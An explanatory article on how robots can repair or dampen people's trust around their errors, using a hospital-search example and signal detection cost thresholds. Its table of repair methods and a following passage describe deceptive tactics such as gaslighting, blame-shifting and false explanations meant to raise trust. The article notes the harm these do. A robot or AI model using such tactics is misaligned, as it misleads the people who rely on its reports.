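# Trust repair and trust dampening in human-robot teams: what a robot should say before and after its errors

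## What does it mean to trust a robot teammate the right amount?

A human-robot team consists of at least one person and at least one robot, drone or software agent working towards a shared goal. Robots make mistakes, so the person has to keep deciding how much to rely on what the robot does or reports. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how a robot's behaviour can help people decide well. After an error, the robot might apologise or explain itself to raise trust that the error has damaged (trust repair). It might also warn people that it could fail, to lower trust that is too high (trust dampening). Whether either helps depends on how much trust the robot deserved in the first place.

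In this research, trust usually means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a teammate's actions, based on what they expect the teammate to do. The definition comes from work on organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, and de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) apply it to robots in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*. Someone who watches a robot sort playing cards with nothing at stake may predict its moves very well, but they aren't trusting it with anything because they aren't vulnerable to what it does.

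A teammate's trustworthiness is how much trust it merits, and it has three parts. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe ability as skill and competence, benevolence as having motives in line with the person's own, and integrity as keeping to principles the person accepts. Ability applies easily to machines, but benevolence and integrity apply less well because people may not see a robot as having motives or principles at all. Perceived trustworthiness is the person's estimate of these three qualities, which may be wrong.

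Reliance is behaviour, such as handing the robot a task or acting on what it reports. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a person and a robot search a disused hospital in a training exercise, and instructors have hidden dummies in some of the rooms. The robot enters each room first, and its "room clear" reports are right 85% of the time. After such a report, the person can move on or spend 3 minutes checking the room by hand, which never misses a dummy. A dummy left behind in a ward adds 60 penalty minutes to the team's time, and one left in a storeroom adds 12.

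Ruth assumes the reports are right 99% of the time, while Omar assumes 60%. Each compares the 3 minutes a check takes with the average penalty they expect from moving on without checking.

| Room | Expected penalty for moving on (true rate, 85%) | Ruth's estimate (99%) | Omar's estimate (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward | 9 min | 0.6 min | 24 min |
| Storeroom | 1.8 min | 0.12 min | 4.8 min |

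Ruth never checks a ward that the robot has reported clear. Over 100 such wards, she leaves 15 dummies behind and gets 900 penalty minutes, when checking every ward would have taken 300 minutes. She shows overtrust, which means she trusts the robot more than its trustworthiness warrants. Omar rightly checks the wards, but he also checks the storerooms. This is undertrust, because checking 100 storerooms takes him 300 minutes and moving on would have added only 180 penalty minutes. A partner with calibrated trust, whose perception of the robot's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, would check the wards and skip the storerooms. Trust calibration is the process of bringing the two into line.

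How much Ruth and Omar each lose depends on the penalty for a miss. If *p* is the assumed chance that a report is right, a check is worthwhile whenever that penalty exceeds 3/(1 − *p*) minutes. This threshold is 20 minutes at the true rate, 300 at Ruth's assumed rate and 7.5 at Omar's. Ruth therefore skips worthwhile checks when the penalty is between 20 and 300 minutes, and Omar makes checks that aren't worthwhile when it is between 7.5 and 20. Outside those ranges, each acts as a calibrated partner would.

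A simulated search mission in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) put participants in much the same position. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each site. Participants could send in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds, or go straight in and lose 5 points of health if they met a threat. The stakes are higher outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined the controllers' potential gains.

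An estimate can also be right on average but wrong for every room. Suppose the robot's reports are right 95% of the time in the two-thirds of rooms without smoke and 65% of the time in the third with smoke, which still averages 85%. A partner who assumes 85% everywhere will move on from smoky storerooms without checking them, although this loses 4.2 minutes on average and a check takes only 3. This partner lacks what Lee and See call resolution, meaning how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

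### Why errors damage trust

A trust violation is an action or omission that does not fit the trust a person currently places in the teammate. On this definition the damage comes from the gap between expectation and outcome, so the same error can be a serious violation for one partner and hardly any for another. Ruth would put the chance of any error in ten "room clear" reports at just under 10%, but the real chance is 80%, so if she learned the truth about all ten, she would probably find an error she had not expected. Omar expects four errors in ten reports and will typically see only one or two, so he has a reason to trust the robot more. De Visser and colleagues also count unusually good performance as a violation, because it too differs from what the person expected.

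Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, measured the fall. In their experiment 54 people assembled tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, after the experimenters had told them that it might occasionally make minor errors. After one error-free puzzle, trust ratings averaged 6.66 out of 7. In the next puzzle the robot froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one, and the average dropped to 5.69. The researchers draw on expectancy violation theory, which predicts stronger negative reactions when events depart from the expectations people have formed. The general caution at the start did not stop people from giving near-perfect ratings after a single good puzzle. (Everybody heard it, though, so the experiment can't show whether ratings would have been even higher without it.)

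Errors do not always lower trust. In the experiment in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block without errors and then rose after the robot's failures, which surprised the researchers.

Many people seem to start out closer to Ruth than to Omar. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have not yet seen a machine work commonly assume that it is perfect, which is known as the perfect automation schema. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found a related bias in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. They had 113 people watch another person and a robot make the same kind of visual judgement, then rate how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The robot averaged 54 and the person 46, although the two performed identically, and participants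 also rated the robot as more trustworthy. Prior beliefs about ability appear to cause this bias. In a later experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its answers right and another get 54%. They kept rating the first as more confident even after the researchers made the two equally accurate. These were simple judgements on a screen, and the gap between robot and person shrank when the task was to name the emotion on a face, so the bias probably varies with how machine-like the job seems.

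Rigid expectations may affect how far trust falls after errors more than high ones do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates expecting a lot of automation from believing that it works either perfectly or not at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after errors. Someone who holds this belief could go from Ruth's position to Omar's after a single failure, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people do often underestimate automation they know to be imperfect.

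### How good experience breeds overtrust

People who start out unsure about a robot can also come to trust it too much if it works well for long enough. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each simulated day, they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and facts that they generally enjoyed, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot worked every day for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner spent those days in the jungle.

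| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Information from before the trip did little to prevent this. Participants who had watched a video of the robot botching a meal started with much less trust in it than those who had watched it succeed (3.5 against 6.5). After one good week the difference had shrunk to 6.8 against 7.6, and the video had no significant effect on the number of checks or cat deaths. Customer reviews mattered even less at first, but after the failures, people who had read enthusiastic reviews trusted the robot less than people who had read bad ones (2.98 against 3.87). One would expect this if disappointment depends on how far the robot falls short of expectations.

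This may not have been overtrust. Someone who has seen 21 feedings in a row succeed has decent grounds to expect the next one to succeed, and no real cat was at risk. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call the design unfair, but they define overtrust as any use of a system beyond what it can actually do, whatever the user is thinking. Trust ratings did peak just before the robot performed worst, but a more cautious reading is that a run of successes raises trust and makes people check less, whether or not the robot is about to fail.

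People who overtrust a robot can also miss the evidence that they trust it too much. Ruth doesn't check, so she learns about the dummies only when the instructors add up the penalties. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues note that people who overtrust a robot either don't notice its errors or notice them and don't adjust.

### Measuring trust, and why a higher score may be worse

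The cat study measured trust by questionnaire and by behaviour (the checks). Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures in research on automation, mostly of these two kinds, with a few physiological ones such as heart rate and eye gaze. The most cited questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. It covers both trust and distrust, and later work has criticised it for a bias towards positive answers. Tabatabaei and colleagues took four items from a newer scale and had people rate how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, so their "trust" is close to perceived ability. Questions that researchers write for their own study are more common than any published scale, and often there is just one, such as "how much do you trust this system?"

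Behavioural measures include how often people follow a robot's recommendations, leave it in control, double-check its work or take over from it. These measures are closer to what matters for safety, but they are harder to interpret as trust. A busy person may leave a robot alone because they have no time to do anything else. An observer in the hospital wards would see both Omar and a calibrated partner check every room, and couldn't tell which of them was calibrated. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the general point that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine even when one considers it trustworthy and the other doesn't.

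The trust people report in a robot can differ completely from the trust they show in their behaviour, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several studies in which it did. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made people think it less reliable and trustworthy but did not make them less willing to follow its instructions, even strange ones.

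Measuring calibration requires knowing what the robot can do as well as how much a person trusts it, so a trust rating or a count of checks is not enough on its own. For their survey of calibration research, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) started from more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded, for instance, studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but never compared it with the system's ability, because such studies can't show whether a rise in trust was appropriate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, criticises the amount of research that still measures trust with one overall self-report.

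As a rule of thumb, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, treat "I trust it moderately" and "I mostly trust it" as the healthy range, and "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. This usefully corrects the habit of reading the top of the scale as the best result. But no fixed range can be right for every system, because complete trust is perfectly calibrated when a machine never fails, and even moderate trust is far too much when it performs very badly.

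A more direct method is to ask for an estimate in the same units as the robot's record. Asked how many of the next 100 "room clear" reports will be right, Ruth answers 99, which is 14 too high, and Omar answers 60, which is 25 too low. Their average of 79.5 is close to the robot's record of 85, although neither estimate is. Suppose Ruth then sees some of the robot's errors and lowers her estimate to 85. She trusts the robot less than before, and her trust is now perfectly calibrated. If an apology from the robot raises her estimate back to 99, researchers who track only her trust score will record a successful repair, even though Ruth will go back to leaving dummies in the wards.

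## What are trust repair and trust dampening?

An apology that pushes Ruth's estimate back up to 99 is still trust repair, even though it leaves her worse off, because researchers define repair by its purpose, which is to raise trust. A robot can do that even when the person already trusted it enough. Trust dampening is meant to lower trust.

### From married couples to robot teammates

The two terms go back to research on marriage by the psychologist John Gottman. For *Marital processes predictive of later dissolution* (1992), he and Robert Levenson studied 73 married couples in 1983 and again in 1987, and divided them into "regulated" and "nonregulated" couples. In a regulated conversation, the running count of positive expressions minus negative ones keeps rising. The nonregulated couples rated their marital problems as more severe, were less satisfied with the marriage in both years,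 and had poorer health in 1987.

Repair gets a conversation back on course. The Gottman Institute's *Marriage and Couples* describes it as the ability to rebound from conflict, and YES! Magazine's *This Is Better Than an Apology* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as a silly smile, a pause, or agreeing with part of what the other person said. The Gottman Institute's *Repair is the Secret Weapon of Emotionally Connected Couples* cites Gottman's estimate that both partners are emotionally available only 9% of the time. By that estimate, lapses are normal, and a lot depends on what couples do after they fail each other.

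De Visser and colleagues credit Gottman with strategies both for repairing trust when it is too low and for dampening it when it is too high. They propose a similar approach for teams of people and robots, which will also have regular lapses. A silly smile can end a quarrel without changing what either partner believes. But Ruth misjudges how often the robot's reports are right, and a friendlier mood won't correct that. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, warns more generally that researchers have to test findings about people before applying them to machines, which have no intentions or moral agency.

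De Visser and colleagues define trust repair as behaviour meant to increase trustworthiness and open the other party's "trust stance", and trust dampening as behaviour meant to reduce trustworthiness and close that stance. A trust stance is a person's attitude towards trusting a teammate with a particular task. Someone with an open stance lets the robot do the task and acts on its advice. "Trustworthiness" must mean perceived trustworthiness here, because apologising doesn't change how often the hospital robot's reports are right, which is 85% of the time.

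These definitions leave out whether the person's trust was wrong to begin with. Elsewhere in the paper, de Visser and colleagues describe repair as reducing undertrust and dampening as reducing overtrust, as do de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*. On that narrower reading, an apology to Ruth while her estimate is 99 isn't repair, because she has no undertrust to reduce. The broader reading is easier to use in experiments, because researchers can call an apology repair without first establishing whether trust was too low.

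### Methods for repairing trust

Suppose the robot reports Ward 3 clear and Ruth moves on. When she goes back for her torch, she finds a dummy behind a bed. The robot missed it because smoke had blocked its thermal camera. De Visser and colleagues list fifteen ways to repair trust, including five kinds of apology and three kinds of denial. Here are the main methods, each with a sentence the hospital robot might use.

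| Method | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Apology (admits fault and expresses remorse) | "I got Ward 3 wrong, and I'm sorry." |
| Apology with a promise to improve | "I'm sorry I missed the dummy. From now on I'll scan smoky wards twice." |
| Apology that faults a process | "I'm sorry. My camera check failed to pick up the smoke." |
| Explanation (gives the cause without admitting fault) | "Smoke blocked my thermal camera in Ward 3." |
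| Denial (accepts that there was an error but rejects the blame) | "My report on Ward 3 was wrong, but I wasn't at fault." |
| Blaming (faults someone else, without apology or denial) | "The instructors put too much smoke in Ward 3." |
| Downgrading (plays down the error) | "I missed a dummy, but one dummy hardly matters." |
| Statement of proficiency | "I'm an expert at searching wards." |
| Gaslighting (claims that there was no error) | "There was no dummy in Ward 3." |

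Their list includes promises only as part of an apology. *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration*, a review of this research by Huang and Li (2023), treats commitment as a separate method. It also includes promises exchanged before an interaction starts, such as an agreement between a person and a robot to compete fairly. Promises are unusual among the methods because keeping one can change how much trust the robot deserves. If a second scan does catch more dummies in smoky wards, Ruth should trust the reports from those wards more than before.

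An explanation can improve Ruth's estimate even if the robot stays the same. Once she knows that smoke blocks the camera, she has a reason to check smoky rooms and no new reason to distrust the others. "I'm sorry" gives her no information about either kind of room. Kox calls the first kind of repair informational and the second affective, meaning that it appeals to the emotions. People probably need less attention to take in affective repair, so it should suffer less when they are busy. Kox notes that its effects may be less lasting.

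Most apologies in experiments combine an explanation with an expression of regret. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, list six things an apology can contain: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. In their experiments, a drone searched a house ahead of the participant and wrongly reported that the way was clear. Its apology blamed a "faulty signal from infrared camera" or, in a second building, faulty object detection, and then expressed regret for the danger. De Visser and colleagues would probably classify this as an apology that blames a process. Comparing the whole apology with silence can't show which parts affected trust, and apologies in other studies may contain different parts.

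The definition requires only a purpose, so dishonest methods qualify too. The robot could raise Ruth's trust by falsely persuading her that Ward 3 was empty. An untrue explanation would be nearly as bad. If the robot blames smoke for an error caused by a worn-out sensor, Ruth will check the smoky rooms and skip others where the robot is just as likely to be wrong.

### Methods for dampening trust

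The list for dampening is shorter, with six methods. Suppose the robot is now outside Ward 7, which is also full of smoke.

| Method | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Lowering expectations | "There's a lot of smoke in here, so I may not search this ward well." |
| Expressing reduced confidence | "I'm not confident that I can search this ward." |
| Adding a caveat | "I can't look inside cupboards." |
| Conveying the system's limits | "I can search open floors in clear air. I can't search through thick smoke or under blankets." |
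| Asking for help | "I can't work out how to get past this trolley. Could you check the far corner?" |
| Giving a timely warning | "The next two wards are smoky. You may want to search them yourself." |

These overlap so much that one sentence could easily count as two or three. They differ more in how much they help a person decide what to do. Ruth can use a warning about smoke to choose which storerooms to check. A general caution such as "I sometimes make mistakes" doesn't help her choose, and if it frightens her into checking every storeroom, she will spend 3 minutes in each smoke-free one to avoid an average penalty of 0.6 minutes. Such a caution may also have little effect, since one did not prevent near-perfect ratings in Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment.

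De Visser and colleagues mention other ways to dampen trust, such as showing people the robot's past performance or what a failure looks like, as the video of the botched cat meal did in Ullrich and colleagues' study. They also suggest likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely a danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent.

Huang and Li define trust dampening more broadly, including measures that don't depend on what the robot says about itself. For example, people may have to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, or wait longer to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI advice. In the hospital, Ruth might have to write down how likely she thinks a dummy is before she hears the robot's report. De Visser and colleagues' definition wouldn't cover this, because it requires a teammate to dampen trust in itself.

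### Direction and timing

The rule that repair comes after an error and dampening before it is only roughly true. It fits most of the examples above, since the apologies and denials are about what happened in Ward 3 and the warnings are about what might happen in Ward 7. It also fits the part of de Visser and colleagues' theory in which the choice between repair and dampening depends on whether the robot foresaw the error, so a robot that expects to fail lowers expectations before it acts.

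However, the same paper calls both approaches "reactive" in the sections that describe the methods. There, dampening follows a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody else has noticed. The paper also recommends dampening when people first meet a new machine and expect too much of it. Repair also applies to people who distrust a robot from the start, before they have seen it make an error.

Direction (whether the robot's behaviour is meant to raise or lower trust) and timing are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

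| | Before an error | After an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Raise trust** | Omar, who assumes 60%, is about to work with the robot for the first time: "85 of my last 100 reports were right." | Ruth has found the dummy in Ward 3: "I'm sorry. I'll scan smoky wards twice from now on." |
| **Lower trust** | Ruth is waiting outside Ward 7: "There's a lot of smoke in here, so I may miss something." | Ruth has left Ward 5 without noticing a dummy there: "I've gone over my pictures of Ward 5 again, and I think I missed one." |

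The simple rule leaves out the bottom right cell. Ruth doesn't know about the error in Ward 5 until the robot tells her, so the robot is speaking after its error but before her trust has been damaged. If she goes back, she spends 3 minutes on a check and avoids a 60-minute penalty, which saves the team 57 minutes even though a questionnaire would show a fall in trust.

Lucky successes don't quite fit the table, because they involve no error. Suppose smoke hides half of a ward, the robot reports the whole ward clear anyway, and Ruth checks by hand and finds nothing. The success strengthens her trust in the robot, although it is little evidence of how well the robot can search through smoke. The robot could tell her, "I was right, but I couldn't see the far half of the room." This message belongs with the Ward 5 message if one reads the columns as before and after the robot acts.

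### Cases that researchers classify differently

In one of the five apologies de Visser and colleagues list, the robot says nothing straight after its error and apologises only when it next approaches a similar situation. Huang and Li describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues with simulated fire emergencies, in which an apology right after the robot's error did not work but an apology with a promise during the emergency did. A late apology comes after one error and before another possible one, so its column in the table depends on which error one counts from. It is clearer whether the robot's words raise or lower trust. If the robot spoke about its Ward 3 mistake outside Ward 7, "I'm sorry about Ward 3, and I'll scan this one twice" would raise Ruth's trust in the coming report, while "I missed a dummy in Ward 3, and this ward is just as smoky" would lower it.

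Transparency means making a robot's performance, workings or purpose easier to see. It can support both repair and dampening, so de Visser and colleagues list its methods separately. If the robot reports a storeroom "clear, with 70% certainty", Ruth, who assumed 99%, should trust the report less, and Omar, who assumed 60%, should trust it more. The robot can give both of them the same honest report without first estimating how much each trusts it.

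Explanations are similarly hard to classify. De Visser and colleagues include them among the methods of repair, give them a separate list, and put "explain why things fail" under transparency. Later they cite research in which a robot's automatically generated explanations improved trust and team performance, especially when the robot had low ability, and they call these explanations a dampening strategy. That label is odd unless "improved" means that trust became better calibrated.

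Huang and Li use "trust promoting" for everything that raises trust that is too low. They prefer it to "trust repair" because repair suggests that something has broken, and a person who never trusted the robot has no trust to restore. That fits the ordinary meaning of "repair" and Omar's first meeting with the robot, but it is a weaker objection to de Visser and colleagues, who explicitly include initial distrust under repair. Huang and Li also repeat the confusion about timing. They define dampening as a response to undetected errors and unexpected successes, but they list warnings about a difficult task among its methods.

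Researchers disagree about how to classify statements of uncertainty, and this disagreement affects how one reads the experiments more than any other. De Visser and colleagues classify them as transparency, although their list of dampening methods also includes expressing reduced confidence. Huang and Li say that such statements help to dampen excessive trust. Kox and colleagues, whose drone gave some of its advice with a percentage attached, consider them a preventive form of trust repair, and Kox keeps this classification in the later thesis. As a precedent, Kox and colleagues cite a study in which people heard beforehand that a task was difficult for the robot, which De Visser and colleagues would call lowering expectations.

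The same statement can both dampen trust and repair it. Suppose that Ruth's estimate drops from 99 to 85 when the robot tells her how unsure it is, and then to 80 when she finds a dummy. Without the statement, her estimate would have stayed at 99 until she found the dummy and then dropped to 60. The statement dampens her trust by 14 points before the error, but after the error her trust is 20 points higher than it would have been, which is why Kox and colleagues think of it as repair done in advance. A study that measures trust only at the end would miss the dampening.

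The word "dampening" is used in two opposite senses. Kox and colleagues write that uncertainty communication "dampened the decline in trust", meaning that trust fell less after the error. De Visser and colleagues write about dampening trust, meaning lowering it. If Ruth's estimate stays at 99 after she finds a dummy, that is complete dampening in the first sense and none in the second.

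## How should an expected error decide what the robot does?

A robot that can either lower Ruth's trust or repair it needs a rule for choosing which to do. De Visser and colleagues base the choice on whether the robot expected to violate its teammate's trust and whether it then did. They borrow the idea from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. In their version, the robot tries to detect its own failure in advance, and that failure is the signal.

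### The four outcomes

| Outcome | Did the robot expect to fail? | Did it fail? | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | Yes | Yes | Lower expectations beforehand and refer back to the warning afterwards |
| Miss | No | Yes | Repair trust |
| False alarm | Yes | No | Nothing more (its warning was needless self-criticism) |
| Correct rejection | No | No | Nothing in particular |

Outside Ward 7, the robot has only its own prediction to go on, so it warns Ruth if it expects to fail and says nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it warns her about the smoke and then overlooks a dummy. This is a hit, and the robot can refer back to its warning: "The smoke hid that corner, as I feared it might." De Visser and colleagues don't explain why this should help. Perhaps it encourages Ruth to treat the error as evidence about smoke rather than about every room the robot has searched.

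Ward 3 was a miss, because the robot reported it clear without warning and Ruth then found a dummy. De Visser and colleagues think repair matters most after a miss. If a robot usually succeeds and seldom warns, most of its tasks will be correct rejections, so misses can't be the most frequent of the four outcomes, although de Visser and colleagues suggest they may be. But misses could easily outnumber hits if the robot is bad at foreseeing its errors.

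If the robot warns Ruth about Ward 7 and then searches it correctly, the warning was a false alarm. De Visser and colleagues mention that a robot might also calibrate trust after a false alarm, but they don't say how. The robot could tell her, "The smoke was thinner than I expected, and I saw the whole room." They ask for no special act after a correct rejection, although general transparency, such as a display of the robot's past performance, can still help.

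Strictly speaking, the robot has to predict trust violations, which is harder than predicting errors because it must also estimate what each partner expects. Omar expects four errors in every ten reports, so one more error hardly violates his trust. For Ruth, predicting errors works almost as well because nearly every error surprises her.

Another reason to count errors rather than trust violations is that a good warning can keep an error from violating someone's trust. If Ruth takes the warning about Ward 7 seriously, the dummy there won't surprise her, so on the strict definition no violation has occurred. If we counted violations, we would record the robot's most effective warnings as false alarms.

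The table also fits failures better than lucky successes. De Visser and colleagues count unusually good performance as a trust violation too, so a lucky search that the robot didn't foresee would be a miss. Trust would already be too high after the lucky search, and repair would raise it further. Their advice elsewhere in the paper, to dampen trust after a lucky guess, makes more sense.

### Three predictions

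Three of the ten propositions in De Visser and colleagues' theory concern this choice. They are predictions, and the paper reports no experiment that tests them.

- **Proposition 6:** Hits and correct rejections make miscalibrated trust less likely. Misses and false alarms make it more likely.
- **Proposition 7:** Repair helps to raise trust if it comes at the right time and is in proportion to the violation.
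- **Proposition 8:** Dampening makes trust more resilient when the robot expects an error, because it adjusts what the person expects.

Whether Proposition 6 holds for a single task depends on the person's initial estimate. If Ruth finds a dummy after an unexpected error and lowers her estimate from 99 to 90, the miss has brought her closer to the true figure of 85. Correct rejections can move a person's estimate further from the true figure. The cat owners in the safari experiment saw three weeks of successful feeding without a warning, and their trust kept rising until the robot failed.

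The proposition is more convincing as a claim about many tasks. If the robot warns Ruth before most of the rooms it gets wrong and few of the others, she can learn which reports to check. That would improve what Lee and See call resolution, even if her average estimate stayed the same.

Proposition 7 is hard to test without a separate measure of good timing and proportion, because one could always explain a failed apology by saying it came too late or was too small for the error. Proposition 8 is about resilience, and resilient trust can still be inaccurate. Ruth's estimate might stay at 99 after an error because the warning led her to excuse the error, even though 99 is much too high.

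### How often do warnings come true?

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the robot searches 100 rooms in a smoky building and gets 20 wrong. It has an error detector, meaning any method of predicting its own errors, and it warns Ruth whenever the detector flags a room. The detector catches 80% of the errors, which gives 16 hits and 4 misses. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 80 successes, which gives 8 false alarms and 72 correct rejections. Of the robot's 24 warnings, 16 (67%) are correct.

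Now the same robot searches 100 rooms in a building with cleaner air and gets only 5 wrong. On average, the detector produces 4 hits, 1 miss, 9.5 false alarms and 85.5 correct rejections. Only about 30% of its warnings (4 of 13.5) are correct. The detector is as good as before, but it has fewer errors to find and more successes to flag by mistake.

Odds make the calculation quicker. The detector is eight times as likely to flag an error (80%) as a success (10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 8. In the smoky building, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 2 to 1, a 67% chance of an error. In the cleaner building, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19, a 30% chance.

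Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a general formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate (here, how common errors are) changes. The formula gives the same 30%, but it assumes that nothing else about the errors or successes has changed. This could easily be false for a real robot. If most errors in the cleaner building involve dummies under blankets, a detector that looks for smoke will catch far fewer than 80% of them.

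Designers of car collision warnings have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that collisions are so rare that few alarms will signal a real one, even if the system detects most collisions and has a low false alarm rate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* adds that rare hazards raise the false alarm rate further if designers also want few misses. Operators may then start to ignore the alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The same paper cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that an automated aid may improve on a person's performance alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

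A robot's warnings can become less believable as it makes fewer errors. Suppose its detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of successes. At 20 errors in 100 attempts, 67% of its warnings come true. If errors fall to 5 in 100, the detector must wrongly flag only about 2% of successes to maintain that rate.

### When is a warning worth giving?

A warning that is probably false can still be worth giving if an unexpected error would cause a large enough loss. Let *p* be the chance that the robot will get a task wrong, C_FA the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a miss. Assume for now that hits and correct rejections cause no loss.

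If the robot warns, it pays only when it would have succeeded, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it pays only when it fails, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Warning is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_miss.

Adding *p* × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

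De Visser and colleagues don't give a threshold. The rule is a special case of one Elkan derives for any system that sorts cases into two classes. Elkan points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be best, such as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

At a threshold of 20%, the robot should warn Ruth about flagged rooms in both buildings, even though most of its warnings in the cleaner building will be false. The next table adds a third building, where only 2 rooms in 100 go wrong. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 4.

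| Errors in 100 rooms | Warnings that come true | Cost if the robot warns about flagged rooms | Cost if it never warns | Cost if it always warns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 24 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 30% | 13.5 | 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 14% | 11.4 | 8 | 98 |

In the third building the robot would do better to ignore its detector. The break-even point is about 3 errors in 100 rooms.

Assuming that a hit takes no time can matter a lot. In the training exercise, a check takes 3 minutes and a dummy left in a storeroom adds 12 penalty minutes. If Ruth checks whenever the robot warns her, she spends the 3 minutes whether or not the robot was wrong. A warning therefore saves time on average only if 12 × *p* is more than 3, so *p* must be above 25%. The simple rule, which treats a hit as taking no time, puts the threshold at 3/(3 + 12), or 20%. It gives the correct 25% if the time lost to a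 miss is counted as only what a warning would have saved, which is 12 − 3 = 9 minutes, because 3/(3 + 9) is 25%. For a ward, where a dummy adds 60 minutes, the threshold is 3/(3 + 57), or 5%.

Elkan found a similar mistake in the costs published with a set of German loan data. Refusing a customer who would have defaulted had a cost of 0, and refusing one who would have repaid had a cost of 1, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The profit from a loan should instead be counted when the bank accepts a customer who repays. Elkan therefore recommends measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline.

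With the corrected thresholds, a 15% chance of error justifies a warning outside a ward but not outside a storeroom. This applies to Ruth, who checks only when the robot warns her. Omar checks every room anyway, so a warning makes no difference to him, but he would save time if the robot told him which storerooms he could safely skip. "Nothing in particular" is therefore poor advice for correct rejections when the partner trusts the robot too little.

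False alarms may also do harm beyond wasting time. Suppose each one makes Ruth slightly less likely to act on later warnings, and that this is as bad as losing another 3 minutes. The storeroom threshold then rises from 25% to 6/(6 + 9), or 40%. The robot gets 35% of its reports from smoky storerooms wrong, so it should warn her about them under the old threshold but not under the new one. Without an estimate of this harm, a designer can't set the threshold with much confidence.

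### False alarms that help

De Visser and colleagues are unsure how bad false alarms are. They worry that a robot that plays down its abilities without reason may lose trust over time. But they suggest that a false alarm "may not be bad overall", because lower expectations may prompt the operator to guide the robot more closely.

If the operator does so, it becomes harder to tell which warnings were false. Suppose Ruth hears the warning about Ward 7 and steers the robot around a trolley to a spot with less smoke, where it finds the dummy. Because the robot gave a warning and then succeeded, its record shows a false alarm, even though it would have failed without her help. If designers used such records to make the robot warn less often, it would make the errors that its warnings had been preventing.

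People may also forgive a needless warning if they can see the reason for it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 people in a driving simulator. One group had an accurate warning system, one had no system, and two had systems that each gave 17 alarms, only 5 (29%) of which required the driver to act. In one of these two groups, nothing on the road explained the 12 needless alarms, while in the other they came with visible events that turned out to be harmless, such as a car parking.

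| | Accurate system | Needless alarms with a visible reason | Needless alarms without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms that required action | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| How often drivers braked after a needless alarm | – | 82% | 35% |

The two faulty systems score the same in signal detection terms, but drivers trusted one much more than the other. When real danger came, drivers who had seen reasons for the needless alarms braked more often than those with the accurate system. Drivers who hadn't seen reasons slowed down less and were more likely to swerve. Lees and Lee conclude that the usual signal detection categories aren't enough to explain how drivers respond to imperfect warnings.

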